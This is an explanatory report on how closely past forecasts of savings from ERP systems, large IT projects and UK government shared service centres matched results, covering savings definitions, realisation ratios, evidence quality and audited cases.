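# How accurate were past corporate forecasts of savings from enterprise automation?

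## What a savings forecast claims and how it can be checked

Enterprise automation is the use of software to do work that a company's employees used to do, mostly office work such as paying invoices, running payroll and answering customers. Companies usually approve it based on a savings forecast, which is a prediction of how much cost or labour a programme will remove. Such forecasts accompanied enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which put a firm's finance, purchasing, stock, production and personnel records into one piece of software. They also accompanied shared service centres, where one office does back-office work such as payroll for several organisations or departments, and offshoring, which moves work to a firm's own unit or a supplier in another country. Later forecasts accompanied robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to carry out office tasks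 through existing screens and programs, and similar forecasts now accompany artificial intelligence. It matters how much of the predicted savings companies usually achieved, because boards are now approving AI budgets, and forecasters are predicting job losses, based on claims of much the same form.

The new savings claims also rest partly on the old ones. The Star's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026) reported that the consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 companies with revenue above $100 million, finishing in April 2026. Bain & Company's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* reported that 44% of them planned to pay for generative AI and AI agents with savings from earlier automation programmes. If those savings came in below forecast, these companies have less money for AI than they planned.

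Other firms cut jobs before automation delivers savings. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, cited Gartner research indicating that workforce reductions are paying for many AI initiatives. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) adds that some firms are cutting jobs anyway. A smaller payroll at such a firm is a real saving but poor evidence that software took over anyone's work.

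### Three kinds of forecast, and who can check them

A business case is a document that compares a project's forecast costs and benefits to justify approving it. *Building Better Business Cases for IT Investments* (Ward, Daniel and Peppard, 2007) surveyed more than 100 European organisations and found that 96% of respondents had to produce one to get money for IT.

A firm's own staff are best placed to check a business case, because the finance department has records of both the original budget and the later spending, but they seldom do. Peppard, Ward and Daniel (2007), in *Managing the Realization of Business Benefits from IT Investments*, observed that few companies review a system's results after installing it, and suggested that managers already know many of the promised benefits are unlikely to appear. Lefley (2016), in *An exploratory study of the post-audit practices of large UK organisations*,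 similarly concluded from a small sample that many organisations skip the post-audit, the last stage of an investment, which compares the finished project with its proposal.

The forecasts in a business case may be deliberately inflated. In the European survey, 38% of respondents believed that their approach led them to frequently overstate benefits to obtain funding. Peppard and colleagues cite an older survey of the 200 largest UK companies in which 47% admitted to overstating benefits. When a forecast is inflated, a shortfall against it reflects the overstatement as well as the project's performance.

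Public bodies keep more accessible records than companies do, but often too few to check a forecast. The US Postal Service requires a business case for any investment of $1 million or more. In *Projected Savings and Returns on Capital Investment Projects* (2020), the USPS Office of Inspector General reviewed 11 investments completed in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, with projected savings of about $13.7 billion. Managers had approved them mainly for their economic return. Staff had tracked actual savings for only three of the 11 and had kept no supporting records for any, so the auditors could not tell whether the investments had produced the projected savings.

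In Britain, the Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) found robust evaluation plans for 34% of the government's 227 major projects, and for 23% of those in information and communications technology. Only 17% of all the projects had a robust plan for judging value for money. These are plans, so the share of projects that complete an evaluation could be even lower. Checking should now become easier for outsiders because major projects must publish their business cases, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026).

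Executives' survey answers are a much looser kind of forecast. In autumn 2026 the accounting firm Deloitte asked 66 UK finance chiefs about AI, and 52% (about 34 people) expected it to cut headcount. The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms, CFOs say* (2026) presented this result as a forecast for the coming year. Even if the 66 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Surveys of this kind normally keep respondents anonymous, so only the survey firm could check which of them made cuts. A forecast of "fewer staff" also doesn't specify how many, so it would be correct whether a company cut five posts or five thousand.

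An announcement to investors is dated and names the company, so anyone can compare it with the later accounts. In the United States, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, advise in the restructuring guidance in *Topic 5* that a company should quantify the savings it expects, give the period in which they will begin, and disclose whether higher costs or lower revenue elsewhere will offset them. If the savings later fall short or arrive late, the company should discuss that outcome and its reasons. A company that followed this guidance fully would put the forecast and the result in the same series of filings.

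Companies do not always follow SEC guidance on restructuring disclosures. Deloitte's *Discontinued Operations, Assets Held for Sale, and Restructuring Charges* reproduces a letter in which SEC staff asked a company for disclosures it had left out. The guidance covers formal plans with exit costs such as severance pay, so it may never apply to a chief executive's general remark that AI will lower costs. When it does not apply, only analysts and journalists check the claim, case by case.

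### What counts as a saving

*The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), published by the UK Treasury, defines savings in terms that also work for companies. A gross saving is a lasting fall in the cost of running a service, and a net saving is what remains after subtracting the cost of achieving it. For example, a department that replaces an IT system to employ fewer people must subtract the new system's investment and running costs from the fall in staff costs to calculate its net saving. The Treasury's definition of efficiency savings excludes some things that managers like to count, such as delaying a project into next year or cancelling it.

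A cashable saving lowers spending, for example through fewer staff or a cancelled contract. Capacity freed is the working time that a system takes over, whether or not spending falls. Companies usually measure it in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. In the Treasury's example, ten staff handle 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system raises that to 150. The department could make a cashable saving by handling 100 queries with about seven staff, or it could keep all ten and handle 150, which would improve the service but leave spending unchanged. The Boston Consulting Group's *Cost Advantage with Applied AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI, describing productivity as "fundamentally an output concept, not a cost one".

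Adding cash-releasing savings to savings that release no cash can overstate how much spending fell. For 2021–22, the UK's Cabinet Office reported £3.4 billion of cash-releasing savings and £1.0 billion of savings that released no cash, according to the National Audit Office's *Cabinet Office functional savings* (2023). Quoting the £4.4 billion total as money saved would overstate the fall in spending by 29%.

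A run-rate saving is the rate of saving at one point in time, expressed as a yearly amount. A company that spends $1 million less in December than it used to can therefore report a run-rate saving of $12 million. The payback period is the time a project takes to recover its cost.

Two other measures compare the forecast with the result. The realisation ratio is the achieved saving divided by the forecast saving, so a ratio of 0.6 means the company achieved 60% of the saving it forecast. The percentage-point shortfall is the forecast saving minus the achieved saving, both as a percentage of the original cost.

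### One project, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A company spends $50 million a year on its back office. In a business case, it proposes a system that will take over the work of 100 FTE, each costing $100,000 a year, and so save $10 million a year. The system will cost $15 million to build and is due to start on 1 October. The company assumes that the new system will cost no more to run than the old one.

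It starts exactly a year late. It does take over 100 FTE of hours, but managers remove only 40 posts, all on the day it starts, and the rest of the freed time goes into other work. New licences and maintenance add $1.5 million a year to running costs. (The sums below ignore severance pay.)

| Measure | Forecast | Result | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity freed | 100 FTE | 100 FTE | 1.0 |
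| Gross cashable saving in a full year of operation | $10m | $4m | 0.4 |
| The same, after the added running costs | $10m | $2.5m | 0.25 |
| Gross saving in the first full calendar year after the planned start | $10m | $1m | 0.1 |
| Net saving over five years from the planned start, after build costs | $35m | −$5m | below zero |
| Payback period, from the actual start | 1.5 years | 6 years | – |

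Several different accounts of this project can all be accurate. The team that built the system can report that it arrived late but took over the full 100 FTE of work in the business case. In December, three months after the start, the chief executive can tell investors that the company has reached a run-rate saving of $4 million, although the year's accounts contain only $1 million. The finance director can report $2.5 million a year, and an auditor at the five-year mark will find a loss. If the company had quietly cut its forecast to $4 million when the delay became obvious, it could also publish a realisation ratio of 1.0 for cash. Savings should therefore be checked against the forecast on which the board approved the project.

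The 60 FTE of saved time that did not lead to cuts is the hardest part to judge. If the company was growing and would otherwise have hired 60 people, it is spending $6 million a year less than it would have, even though its accounts show no fall in spending. But usually the only evidence that it would have hired them is an estimate from the people who want credit for the saving.

In a case close to the invented one, a bank that Peppard and colleagues studied installed a $10 million customer relationship system on time, on budget and to specification, but three years later few of the expected benefits had appeared. The researchers note that most organisations judge IT projects by those three criteria, and by them the bank's project was a success.

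### Ratios and percentage points

If a company promises to cut costs by 20% and cuts them by 14%, its realisation ratio is 0.7 and its shortfall is 6 percentage points. A company that promises 8% and delivers 2% has the same shortfall, but its ratio is 0.25. The same shortfall can therefore follow a fairly good forecast or a very bad one, and converting one measure into the other requires knowing how much the company promised.

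Surveys often leave out the ratio of achieved to targeted savings because they sort answers into bands. Bain & Company reports that 37% of companies targeted cost reductions of 11% to 20%, while nearly 40% of those that measured their outcomes achieved 10% or less. These figures do not give a typical ratio. A firm that aimed for 11% and got 10% has a ratio of 0.91, and one that aimed for 20% and got 1% has a ratio of 0.05, but both would be counted as targeting 11% to 20% and achieving 10% or less. Some firms in the lower band may also have targeted 10% or less to begin with.

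### Which evidence deserves most weight

Audits are the strongest evidence of whether a particular saving happened. An auditor did not run the project, can see the ledgers and payroll, and can compare actual spending with the original business case. But audits depend on someone having kept the records, as the Postal Service case shows, and most public audits are of governments.

The next method compares adopters' accounts with those of control firms, which are similar companies that did not adopt the technology. If costs fell by 6% at the adopters and by 4% at the controls, a researcher can credit the technology with roughly 2 percentage points; the rest would probably have happened anyway. This helps avoid crediting automation with savings caused by a hiring freeze or a recession. However, the estimate is only as good as the match between the two groups, and because few firms publish their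 business cases, researchers usually have no forecast to compare it with.

In a matched before-and-after survey, researchers collect a forecast and later collect the result from the same people. This yields a realisation ratio, but respondents assess their own projects, and those whose projects went badly may not reply the second time. Retrospective surveys are weaker because they collect both numbers after the event, when executives may misremember the target as closer to the result than it was. Bain's survey appears to be retrospective. Its results cover only companies that measured their outcomes, and because Bain sells management advice, it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that savings depend on better management.

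Vendor cases, the success stories that suppliers and consultants publish, come last. The seller chooses which customer to feature, what to measure and when. Bain's article reports that a tool at Amazon cut the time tax staff spent on each change in value-added tax rules from 26 minutes to 2, a reduction of 92%. That freed capacity on one task, but the story leaves out, as vendor cases usually do, how many such changes occur in a year, whether spending fell, and what anyone had forecast.

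This order applies to judging a single claimed saving. A careful matched survey of several hundred firms could well be more useful than an audit of one firm for learning what happens at a typical company.

### Base rates and missing failures

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, or how large it was. Reference class forecasting predicts a new project's result from the base rates of similar projects instead of from the project's own plan. Ward and colleagues give a widely repeated success rate of around 30% for IT investments, and mention studies that suggest even this is too high. The figure is not much help without a definition of success. The invented project, for example, would count as a success in the first row of the table and a failure in all the others.

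A base rate can also mislead because of survivor bias, which arises when only programmes that lasted or succeeded report results. If ten programmes each promised $10 million a year, but six delivered $8 million each and companies abandoned the other four, which delivered nothing, a survey of the six would find a realisation ratio of 0.8, compared with 0.48 for all ten.

Selection can also skew the evidence towards failures, since an auditor may pick a programme because it is in trouble, and newspapers prefer to report them. Some projects beat their forecasts. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Capital Projects Return on Investment* found that actual returns on six of nine projects exceeded projected returns by about 87% on average.

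## ERP systems and other large IT projects

Before ERP, most large companies ran separate programs for accounts, stock, production planning and payroll, which were difficult and expensive to connect. With ERP, for example, when a salesperson enters an order, the system can automatically adjust the production plan and stock levels, check the customer's credit and issue the invoice (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002, *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*).

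Business cases for ERP included savings on computing once the old systems had gone, on inventory and on labour, according to *Making ERP Succeed*, a strategy+business article by consultants who advised on such systems. The labour savings covered both production workers and the clerks, planners and supervisors who support them. A company that could see all its orders in one place could also hope to buy more cheaply.

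Many companies had aims other than cutting costs, though. Mint Jutras' *The Real Facts About ERP Implementation* (2019) draws on a survey of 315 manufacturers and distributors, only 46% of which named specific cost savings among their three main goals. In the late 1990s, some companies also wanted to replace old programs that might fail on 1 January 2000. Surveys of ERP "benefits" therefore include gains such as better access to information, which may not lower spending.

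ERP was also slow and expensive to install. Hitt and colleagues estimated that a typical installation cost about $15 million and took 21 months, with benefits starting after 31 months on average. Consultants received about 60% of the money.

### Large IT projects in general

The largest datasets mix ERP with other IT projects. In 2012 the consulting firm McKinsey and the University of Oxford reported on more than 5,400 IT projects. According to McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, projects with initial budgets above $15 million cost 45% more than planned on average and delivered 56% less value than predicted. Software projects had the highest risk of running late and over budget.

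A 56% shortfall is a realisation ratio of 0.44. On these averages, a company that planned to spend $20 million to gain $40 million would have spent $29 million to gain $17.6 million, losing $11.4 million instead of making $20 million.

About a decade later, McKinsey and Oxford Global Projects analysed more than 6,000 projects of all sizes, completed between 2001 and 2017. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* reported that 44% of them delivered the intended benefits. It also gave an average benefit shortfall of 39%, but the summary applies this figure to all projects, while the body text applies it only to those that missed their target. The table shows what each reading implies if every project that met its target delivered exactly the forecast benefit.

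| Average realisation ratio | If 39% is the shortfall for all projects | If 39% is the shortfall for those that missed |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 0.61 | about 0.78 |
| The 56% that missed their target | about 0.30 | 0.61 |

The lower overall figure, 0.61, is probably the right one. The same ambiguity affects McKinsey's cost figures, which show an average overrun of 75% with 59% of projects staying within budget. If the 75% described only the projects that went over budget, and the rest cost exactly what was estimated, the average project would have cost about 1.3 times its estimate. But *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found an average of 1.8 times the estimate across all projects in a similar dataset, much closer to the 1.75 that McKinsey's summary implies.

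Some of McKinsey's other figures are hard to reconcile. If 59% of projects kept to budget and 47% kept to schedule, at least 6% must have done both, and McKinsey reports that about 7% did (one in 14). That would mean nearly nine in ten projects that kept to budget finished late, yet Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that projects over budget are typically also late. Perhaps the percentages come from different subsets of the database, because many projects had cost data but no schedule data. If so, McKinsey's claim that only one project in 200 met its targets for cost, time and benefits is hard to interpret.

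The benefit figures are the least certain. McKinsey found that virtually none of the public-sector projects had measured their benefits after completion, so the average must come almost entirely from private companies. (Evidence on savings from government ERP programmes comes mainly from auditors.) Companies that measure benefits probably also manage them better than most, so the true ratio for all projects is probably below 0.61. But McKinsey sells advice on running such projects and has a commercial interest in showing large shortfalls.

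### Why average cost overruns mislead

Net savings also depend on what the system costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US federal agencies and the rest from companies. They divided the actual cost by the cost estimated in the final business case for the 4,677 projects that had both figures. The mean was 1.8 but the median was 1.0, so about half the projects cost no more than their estimate. The 1,612 ERP projects had a mean of 1.3 and a median of 0.9, so the typical ERP project in this sample cost slightly less than estimated.

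The mean is so much higher than the median because cost overruns follow a power law, in which very large values are rare but far more common than under the bell curve that planners usually assume. In this sample, 495 projects, or about 11%, cost more than twice their estimate. Above that point, the probability density is proportional to *x*^−2.3, where *x* is actual cost divided by estimated cost. The chance that one of these 495 projects costs more than *x* times its estimate is therefore (*x*/2)^−1.3, or 41% for four times the estimate and 12% for ten times.

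The worst overrun in the sample was on a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. It alone raises the mean for the whole sample by about 0.06. When the researchers fitted the curve only to projects whose costs exceeded a cut-off somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate, the tail was so heavy that the distribution had no finite mean. The average overrun in one set of projects is therefore a poor guide to the average in another.

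Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme cases come from dependencies between the parts of a system. In their computer model, a project has 300 components. About half have no links to others, while one has links to 75. When a randomly chosen component goes over budget, every component that depends on it goes over by the same amount, and so do the components that depend on those. Over 5,000 simulated projects, the total costs also fit a power law. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it applies to the real projects. ERP ought to be especially vulnerable, since its purpose is to connect departments, yet it had the lowest average overrun of any project type in the data, possibly because ERP is packaged software, which companies configure instead of writing from scratch.

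The true record is probably worse than these numbers. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached supplied data, and firms with good records may have been more willing to share them. The cost figures also exclude maintenance and operation, and the sample excludes cancelled projects, such as the ERP system that Dell abandoned after two years and more than $200 million, according to strategy+business. Overruns did not get significantly smaller over the 13 years of data.

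For most projects, then, missing benefits are a bigger threat to the business case than extra costs. Suppose a company expects to spend $10 million on a system that saves $4 million a year and so pays for itself in 2.5 years. If the realisation ratio is 0.61 and the system costs $10 million as expected, payback takes 4.1 years. If the company is also among the unlucky 11% or so and the cost doubles, payback takes 8.2 years, by which time it may need to replace the system.

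### What ERP buyers reported

IT World Canada's *Forget ERP dollar savings*, written before 2000, described a study of ERP systems at 63 companies by the research firm Meta Group. Meta compared each system's full cost, including internal staff and support after installation, with its measurable effects on costs and revenue. It found a negative net present value, meaning that the costs exceeded the gains after discounting future amounts to today's value. Some companies had spent up to 50% more than they expected.

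The measurement period may partly explain this result. Meta measured costs over three years and told companies to expect no returns until a system had been running for about two and a half years. If it counted benefits over the same three years, it would have included only about six months of them.

Meta's analysts also thought the calculation was too simple because it left out benefits they couldn't quantify, such as closing the accounts earlier each month. Those benefits may be real, but they are cashable savings only if spending falls.

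Other early figures were worse. According to strategy+business, the Standish Group found an average cost overrun of 178% at companies with revenue above $500 million. Projects therefore cost almost 2.8 times their budgets, compared with 1.3 times for the ERP projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied. Early installations at big companies may have gone especially badly, or Standish's sample may have contained an unusual number of failures.

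The best-known series on ERP benefits comes from Panorama Consulting Solutions, a consultancy that helps companies choose and install ERP systems. Its *2015 ERP Report* (2015) gives these results for five years.

| Share of ERP projects | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received half or less of the expected benefits | 48% | 48% | 60% | 66% | 41% |
| Went over budget | 74% | 56% | 53% | 54% | 55% |
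| Ran late | 61% | 54% | 61% | 72% | 75% |

Over the five years, about half of these projects had a realisation ratio of 0.5 or lower. The year-to-year changes are less informative because the mix of respondents changed. For 2014, Panorama Consulting Solutions combined answers from its own website with answers collected by Mint Jutras, and the share of projects with a ratio of 0.5 or lower fell from 66% to 41%. The new respondents could account for much of that fall.

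The 41% also excludes the 16% of respondents who had no measurable benefits. According to the accompanying text, it is a share of the 81% who did have them, so adding the 16% brings the share of all respondents who received less than half, or nothing, to about 49%. If the 41% is instead a share of all respondents, as the table suggests, the total is 57%.

Mint Jutras found much better results in its own survey of November 2018. Of the 315 respondents, 67% called their ERP project successful or very successful, and only one called it a failure. About 85% had projected how long the system would take to recover its initial cost, and 82% of those said it had done so. Mint Jutras concluded that high failure rates were a myth.

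Both sets of results can be true, because a system can recover its cost without delivering the forecast benefits. Suppose a company spends $5 million on ERP and expects to save $4 million a year, but saves only $1.8 million. It recovers its money in 2.8 years instead of 1.25, and could then tell Mint Jutras that the system had paid for itself. But its realisation ratio is 0.45, which would put it in Panorama's "half or less" group.

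Some people also call a project successful when it has delivered little of what they expected. In Panorama's 2014 data, 58% of respondents rated their project a success, while 49% to 57% had received less than half of the benefits they expected, or none. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% to 15% of them were in both groups. Mint Jutras suspected that its respondents were overrating their success. Those who reported any return had found it in an average of only 2.1 of the six areas the survey listed, such as IT costs and inventory.

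The surveys also reached different people. Panorama recruited respondents through its website, where companies with troubled projects might look for help. Mint Jutras surveyed manufacturers and distributors for Ultra Consultants several years later, when the software was easier to install. Ultra also sells ERP advice and would benefit if buyers were less afraid of failure. Panorama's question is closer to a realisation ratio, so it is more useful for judging savings forecasts, but its respondents were probably not typical.

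Panorama's more recent reports are more favourable, though they are based on different questions. According to Panorama Consulting Group's *2021 ERP Report* (2021), almost three-quarters of organisations that had finished installing their systems received each expected benefit in full. The survey had 112 respondents, of whom 57% had finished. The respondents were smaller organisations than those in the previous year's survey, and many were upgrading existing systems. Panorama wondered whether they had set easy goals. The report also gives average annual revenue as $28.4 million and average headcount as 4,466, which would mean about $6,400 of revenue per employee, so at least one of these averages is probably wrong.

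Panorama Consulting Group's *The 2024 ERP Report* (2024), with 131 respondents, found that well over half of the organisations expecting each type of benefit achieved it. Expected benefits from better stock levels were the least likely to be achieved, although they had been the most likely in the previous year's report. Panorama blamed disrupted supply chains, but with samples this small, chance could also explain the reversal.

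The newest benefit figures come from Panorama's 2025 survey of 172 companies. In *ERP buyers prioritising immediate, tangible value*, Wright (2025) reported that 82% noted higher productivity and efficiency, and 70% noted lower operating or labour costs. The 70% could include a company that expected to save $5 million and saved $50,000. Panorama Consulting Group (2026) found that more than a quarter of organisations had exceeded their budgets, well below the shares from 2010 to 2014. Cheaper cloud software and smaller projects may have made budgets easier to meet, so the improvement may not extend to a multinational replacing its core systems.

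Disappointing results can also persist for years after the software is working. Jones, Zmud and Clark (2008), in *ERP in Practice*, studied six companies at least three years after installation. They surveyed 52 users and 52 managers at five chemical and energy firms, then ran discussion groups at the sixth company. They found that the benefits achieved fell well short of what managers had expected, and that much of the installed software went unused. Users had received little further training after installation. The sample is small, and 30 of the 52 managers worked at one company, but the findings suggest that the shortfall was more than a temporary start-up problem.

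### What company accounts show

Company accounts can be used to check savings without relying on managers to rate their own projects. *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning Systems on Firm Performance* (Poston and Grabski, 2000) compared firms that had installed ERP with control firms. Business cases had promised labour savings, and the adopters did have fewer employees relative to revenue in the year after installation. The control firms reduced their staffing by more, however, so ERP probably didn't cause the reduction. The adopters' costs also rose as a percentage of revenue.

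In *Financial impacts of enterprise resource planning implementations*, Poston and Grabski (2001) examined firms' results for three years after installation. Firms had fewer employees relative to revenue in each year. However, selling, general and administrative expenses did not improve significantly as a share of revenue. These expenses include most office costs, so a large back-office saving should have appeared there. Residual income, the profit left after a charge for the capital a firm uses, did not improve significantly either. The cost of goods sold, which covers making or buying the firm's products, fell relative to revenue, but only in the third year, which is consistent with delayed returns to new technology.

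A company's staffing can fall relative to revenue while its overheads don't, if it spends the savings on software, support and consultants. The average cost per employee may also rise, particularly if the company replaces junior clerks with systems specialists. The statistical tests could have missed modest savings, but the lack of a significant improvement is still evidence against the idea that reducing staff led directly to lower overheads.

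Hitt and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They matched sales records from SAP, the leading ERP supplier, with the accounts of listed US companies from 1986 to 1998, which gave them data on about 350 adopters. After adjusting for industry, year, capital and labour, they found that adopters were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than other firms. The stock market also valued adopters about 13% more highly relative to their assets. Among the largest companies, both gaps were smaller once the researchers accounted for spending on computers, at 1.7% to 2.7% for productivity and under 3% for market value.

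Better-run companies may have been more likely to buy ERP in the first place, and Hitt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out. If ERP did cause the whole difference, producing 2.3% more each year from the same inputs would recover the cost of a system in about 16 months, even at the researchers' upper estimate of 3% of a year's revenue.

The comparison of adopters before, during and after installation is therefore more useful, and its results are much less impressive. Measured by value added (sales minus materials), productivity rose by 3.6% during installation, then fell by 4.7% on completion, ending about 1.1% below where it began. Measured by total output, it rose by 2.4% and then fell by 1.7%, a net gain of about 0.7%. Neither net change is distinguishable from zero.

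Hitt and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why productivity rose before the system was finished. Parts of it may already have been running, or changes companies made alongside it, such as using fewer suppliers, may have brought quick gains. In the second case, a company might have made some of the savings without buying the software. Firms that installed only the core manufacturing, finance and information modules were no more productive than firms without SAP's system, while those that also installed the human resources module were about 8% ahead on value added.

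The results for market value look better. Relative to assets, adopters' market value was 6.3% higher during installation and 7.9% higher by completion. However, share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so this evidence is partly another forecast. The data also end in 1998, soon after many of the installations, so there are few observations of completed systems. SAP supplied the sales records, and one author was an SAP alliance liaison.

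Together, these studies suggest that companies with ERP came to need fewer employees for a given amount of sales, but not that ERP reliably reduced their total costs in the first few years. A realisation ratio can't be calculated from any of these results without the companies' forecasts.

### FoxMeyer and Chevron

FoxMeyer, a US drug wholesaler with annual revenue of more than $5 billion, had the best-known ERP failure. Hitt and colleagues report that it planned to spend $65 million on its SAP system. According to strategy+business, the company had spent more than $100 million after two and a half years, at least 54% more than planned. The new system could process only 2.4% of the overnight orders that the old ones had handled, and it made errors even on those. FoxMeyer went bankrupt and was sold for $80 million.

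The overrun alone is unlikely to have ruined FoxMeyer, because the extra $35 million or so was less than 1% of a year's revenue. Being unable to process orders was far more dangerous for a wholesaler. A system in this condition could hardly have produced whatever savings FoxMeyer had forecast. Savings forecasts usually range from zero to the full promised amount, so they leave out the existing sales a company can lose when a core system fails.

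The software may not have been the only cause of FoxMeyer's bankruptcy. FoxMeyer's side sued SAP and Andersen Consulting, claiming that the SAP system was one reason for the bankruptcy. Because it was seeking damages, it had an incentive to blame the suppliers for as much as it could.

ERP caused less severe trouble at the chocolate maker Hershey. Its new system was three months behind schedule, and Hitt and colleagues note that company officials partly blamed the delay for earnings that were 10% below expectations.

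The oil company Chevron, one of the reported successes, used ERP to cut purchasing costs by 15% and expected to cut them by another 10% soon afterwards, according to strategy+business. Without the original target, we can't calculate a realisation ratio.

It's also unclear whether "purchasing costs" means the price of everything Chevron bought or just the cost of running its purchasing department. For a company that buys $1 billion of goods a year and spends $20 million on the department, a 15% cut would save $150 million under the first meaning and $3 million under the second. If prices did fall, tougher negotiation may have been part of the reason, though the software could have helped by showing Chevron how much it was buying from each supplier.

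Another success, at the software company Autodesk, is easier to interpret. Savings from lower inventory alone paid for its entire ERP installation, according to strategy+business. Unlike freeing staff time, reducing inventory directly releases cash, but much of the gain comes only once. A company that cuts its inventory from $50 million to $40 million frees $10 million in the first year. After that, it saves only the yearly cost of financing, storing and insuring the goods it no longer holds.

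## Government shared service centres and payroll, where auditors checked the savings

Companies seldom publish a business case, let alone its result, but government auditors often publish both. The British and Canadian governments also bought the same kinds of software as companies, from suppliers such as SAP and Oracle, for the same payroll, purchasing and accounting work.

A shared service centre can save money in two ways. It spreads the fixed cost of managers, buildings and software over more transactions, and it gives every department the same process, which is cheaper to run and easier to automate. Both depend on departments joining the centre and giving up their own ways of working.

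### Britain's first centres

In 2004 a review by Sir Peter Gershon recommended that British departments share back-office services, and by 2011 they had set up eight large centres. The National Audit Office's *Efficiency and reform in government corporate functions through shared service centres* (2012) examined five of them. Departments had expected to spend £0.9 billion building these five and running their core services, but spent £1.4 billion.

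Set-up cost £648 million, £67 million more than budgeted. Most of the rest of the extra £0.5 billion must be running costs, which came to roughly £750 million instead of about £320 million. Departments would have had to pay for much of this work anyway, so only part of the £1.4 billion should be counted as a cost of achieving the savings.

The five centres planned to be £159 million ahead, after costs, by the end of 2010–11.

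| Centre | Planned net benefit by 2010–11 | Reported net benefit | Planned time to break even | Latest projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | −£22m | −£129m | 8 years | never |
| Research Councils | −£71m | −£126m | over 10 years | not known |
| Environment | £61m | not tracked | 4 years | not known |
| Work and Pensions | £80m | not tracked | 8 years | not known |
| Justice | £111m | tracked only to break-even | 5 years | 5 years |

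The £255 million net cost that the auditors also highlighted is not comparable with the £159 million, because it covers only Transport and the Research Councils, the two centres still tracking their results. Those two had expected a net cost of £93 million at that stage, so they were £162 million worse off than planned. Even if the other three centres had achieved exactly what they planned, the five together would have lost £3 million instead of saving the forecast £159 million.

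Transport's centre was in the worst position, with a net saving of £1.3 million in 2010–11. At that rate it would need about 99 years to recover its £129 million cost. Only the central department and four agencies had joined, and two of the agencies didn't use all the services.

The Justice centre broke even within five years, ahead of plan, and was saving £33 million a year when it stopped tracking savings. One executive had championed it from the start and made sure customers joined on schedule and took standard services. It had 47,000 core users, compared with 14,000 at Transport and 11,000 at the Research Councils. Running costs per user in 2010–11 were £820 at Justice and £1,600 at the Research Councils.

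Elsewhere, customers often insisted on their own processes. Some Cabinet Office employees were unwilling to use the Work and Pensions system directly, so Work and Pensions staff did extra manual work for them. Staff at Transport's centre copied recruitment data into a separate document because headquarters staff did not want to use the standard screen.

Across all five centres, annual running costs per user fell from about £800 in 2008–09 to £700 in 2010–11. The National Audit Office rated operations at the four centres it visited as adequate to good, but thought departments could have achieved many of the benefits by other means or with less investment. The Department for Transport, for example, had cut corporate services staff by more than 40% by restructuring management.

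Redundancy costs were also far lower than planned. Transport's centre spent £4.5 million on severance instead of £28.3 million, and the Research Councils spent £1.5 million instead of £8.5 million. At three of the centres, staff had left voluntarily or moved to other jobs in their departments. This made the projects cheaper, but moving a clerk to another job in the same department usually frees capacity without producing a cashable saving.

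### The Research Councils

The seven Research Councils, which fund British science, forecast in their business case that they would save £395 million over ten years. According to the National Audit Office's *Shared services in the Research Councils* (2011), they had saved at most £27 million by March 2011 and were at least £73 million behind plan. They had therefore planned to save at least £100 million by then. Their realisation ratio was no higher than 0.27, compared with an average of probably 0.61 in the McKinsey and Oxford database.

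Some of this shortfall arose because the centre started working fully 15 months late, which lowers a ratio calculated early more than one calculated at the end. The Councils still expected to recover their investment, about two years later than planned, but the auditors considered several of the assumptions behind this forecast unsound.

About 85% of the forecast gross savings were supposed to come from buying goods and services more cheaply. The Councils already had joint purchasing arrangements that might have produced some of these savings without a new centre. They claimed £35 million of purchasing savings, but the auditors checked a sample of the larger claims and found that at least 35% of the savings in it were not cash. If that share applied to all the claims, and the £27 million total included them, the cash saved would be about £15 million and the ratio about 0.15.

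The project also cost £130 million, 65% more than its budget of £79 million. Only £2 million of the overspend came from changes in what the Councils wanted. The Councils had hired Fujitsu to build the computer systems before they had a clear design. They paid it £32 million, ended the contract and rebuilt parts of the system themselves.

### Savings from cheaper contracts

The Cabinet Office, which leads work on efficiency across British departments, tried again in 2012. It planned two centres run by private companies and forecast savings of £67 million to £128 million a year. The auditors warned at the time that this forecast included no specific allowance for optimism and that the estimated transition cost looked low.

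Departments saved £90 million in the first two and a half years and spent £94 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Shared service centres* (2016). At the higher forecast of £128 million a year, they would have saved £320 million, which gives a realisation ratio of 0.28. This comparison is too harsh, because they could save £128 million a year only after every customer had moved to the new systems. Against the lower forecast of £67 million a year, the ratio is 0.54.

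Almost none of the £90 million came from new software. Only two of the 26 customer organisations had moved to the new systems, and departments attributed £4 million to changes in how they worked. The other £86 million came mostly from lower charges but included a £20 million fee that one supplier paid to the Cabinet Office. The two suppliers had cut costs to customers by 25% and 21% when they took over. At least one kept largely the same staff and software. Both were likely to lose money until they had moved customers to simpler systems and, in one case, sent work abroad.

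The price cuts saved the departments money, but they are poor evidence that automation had reduced the work. A company that outsources its back office on similar terms could report a large saving in the first year while its supplier loses money.

By 2016 the Cabinet Office expected total savings of £484 million by 2023–24. Even if achieved, this would average £44 million a year over 11 financial years, about a third of the £128 million.

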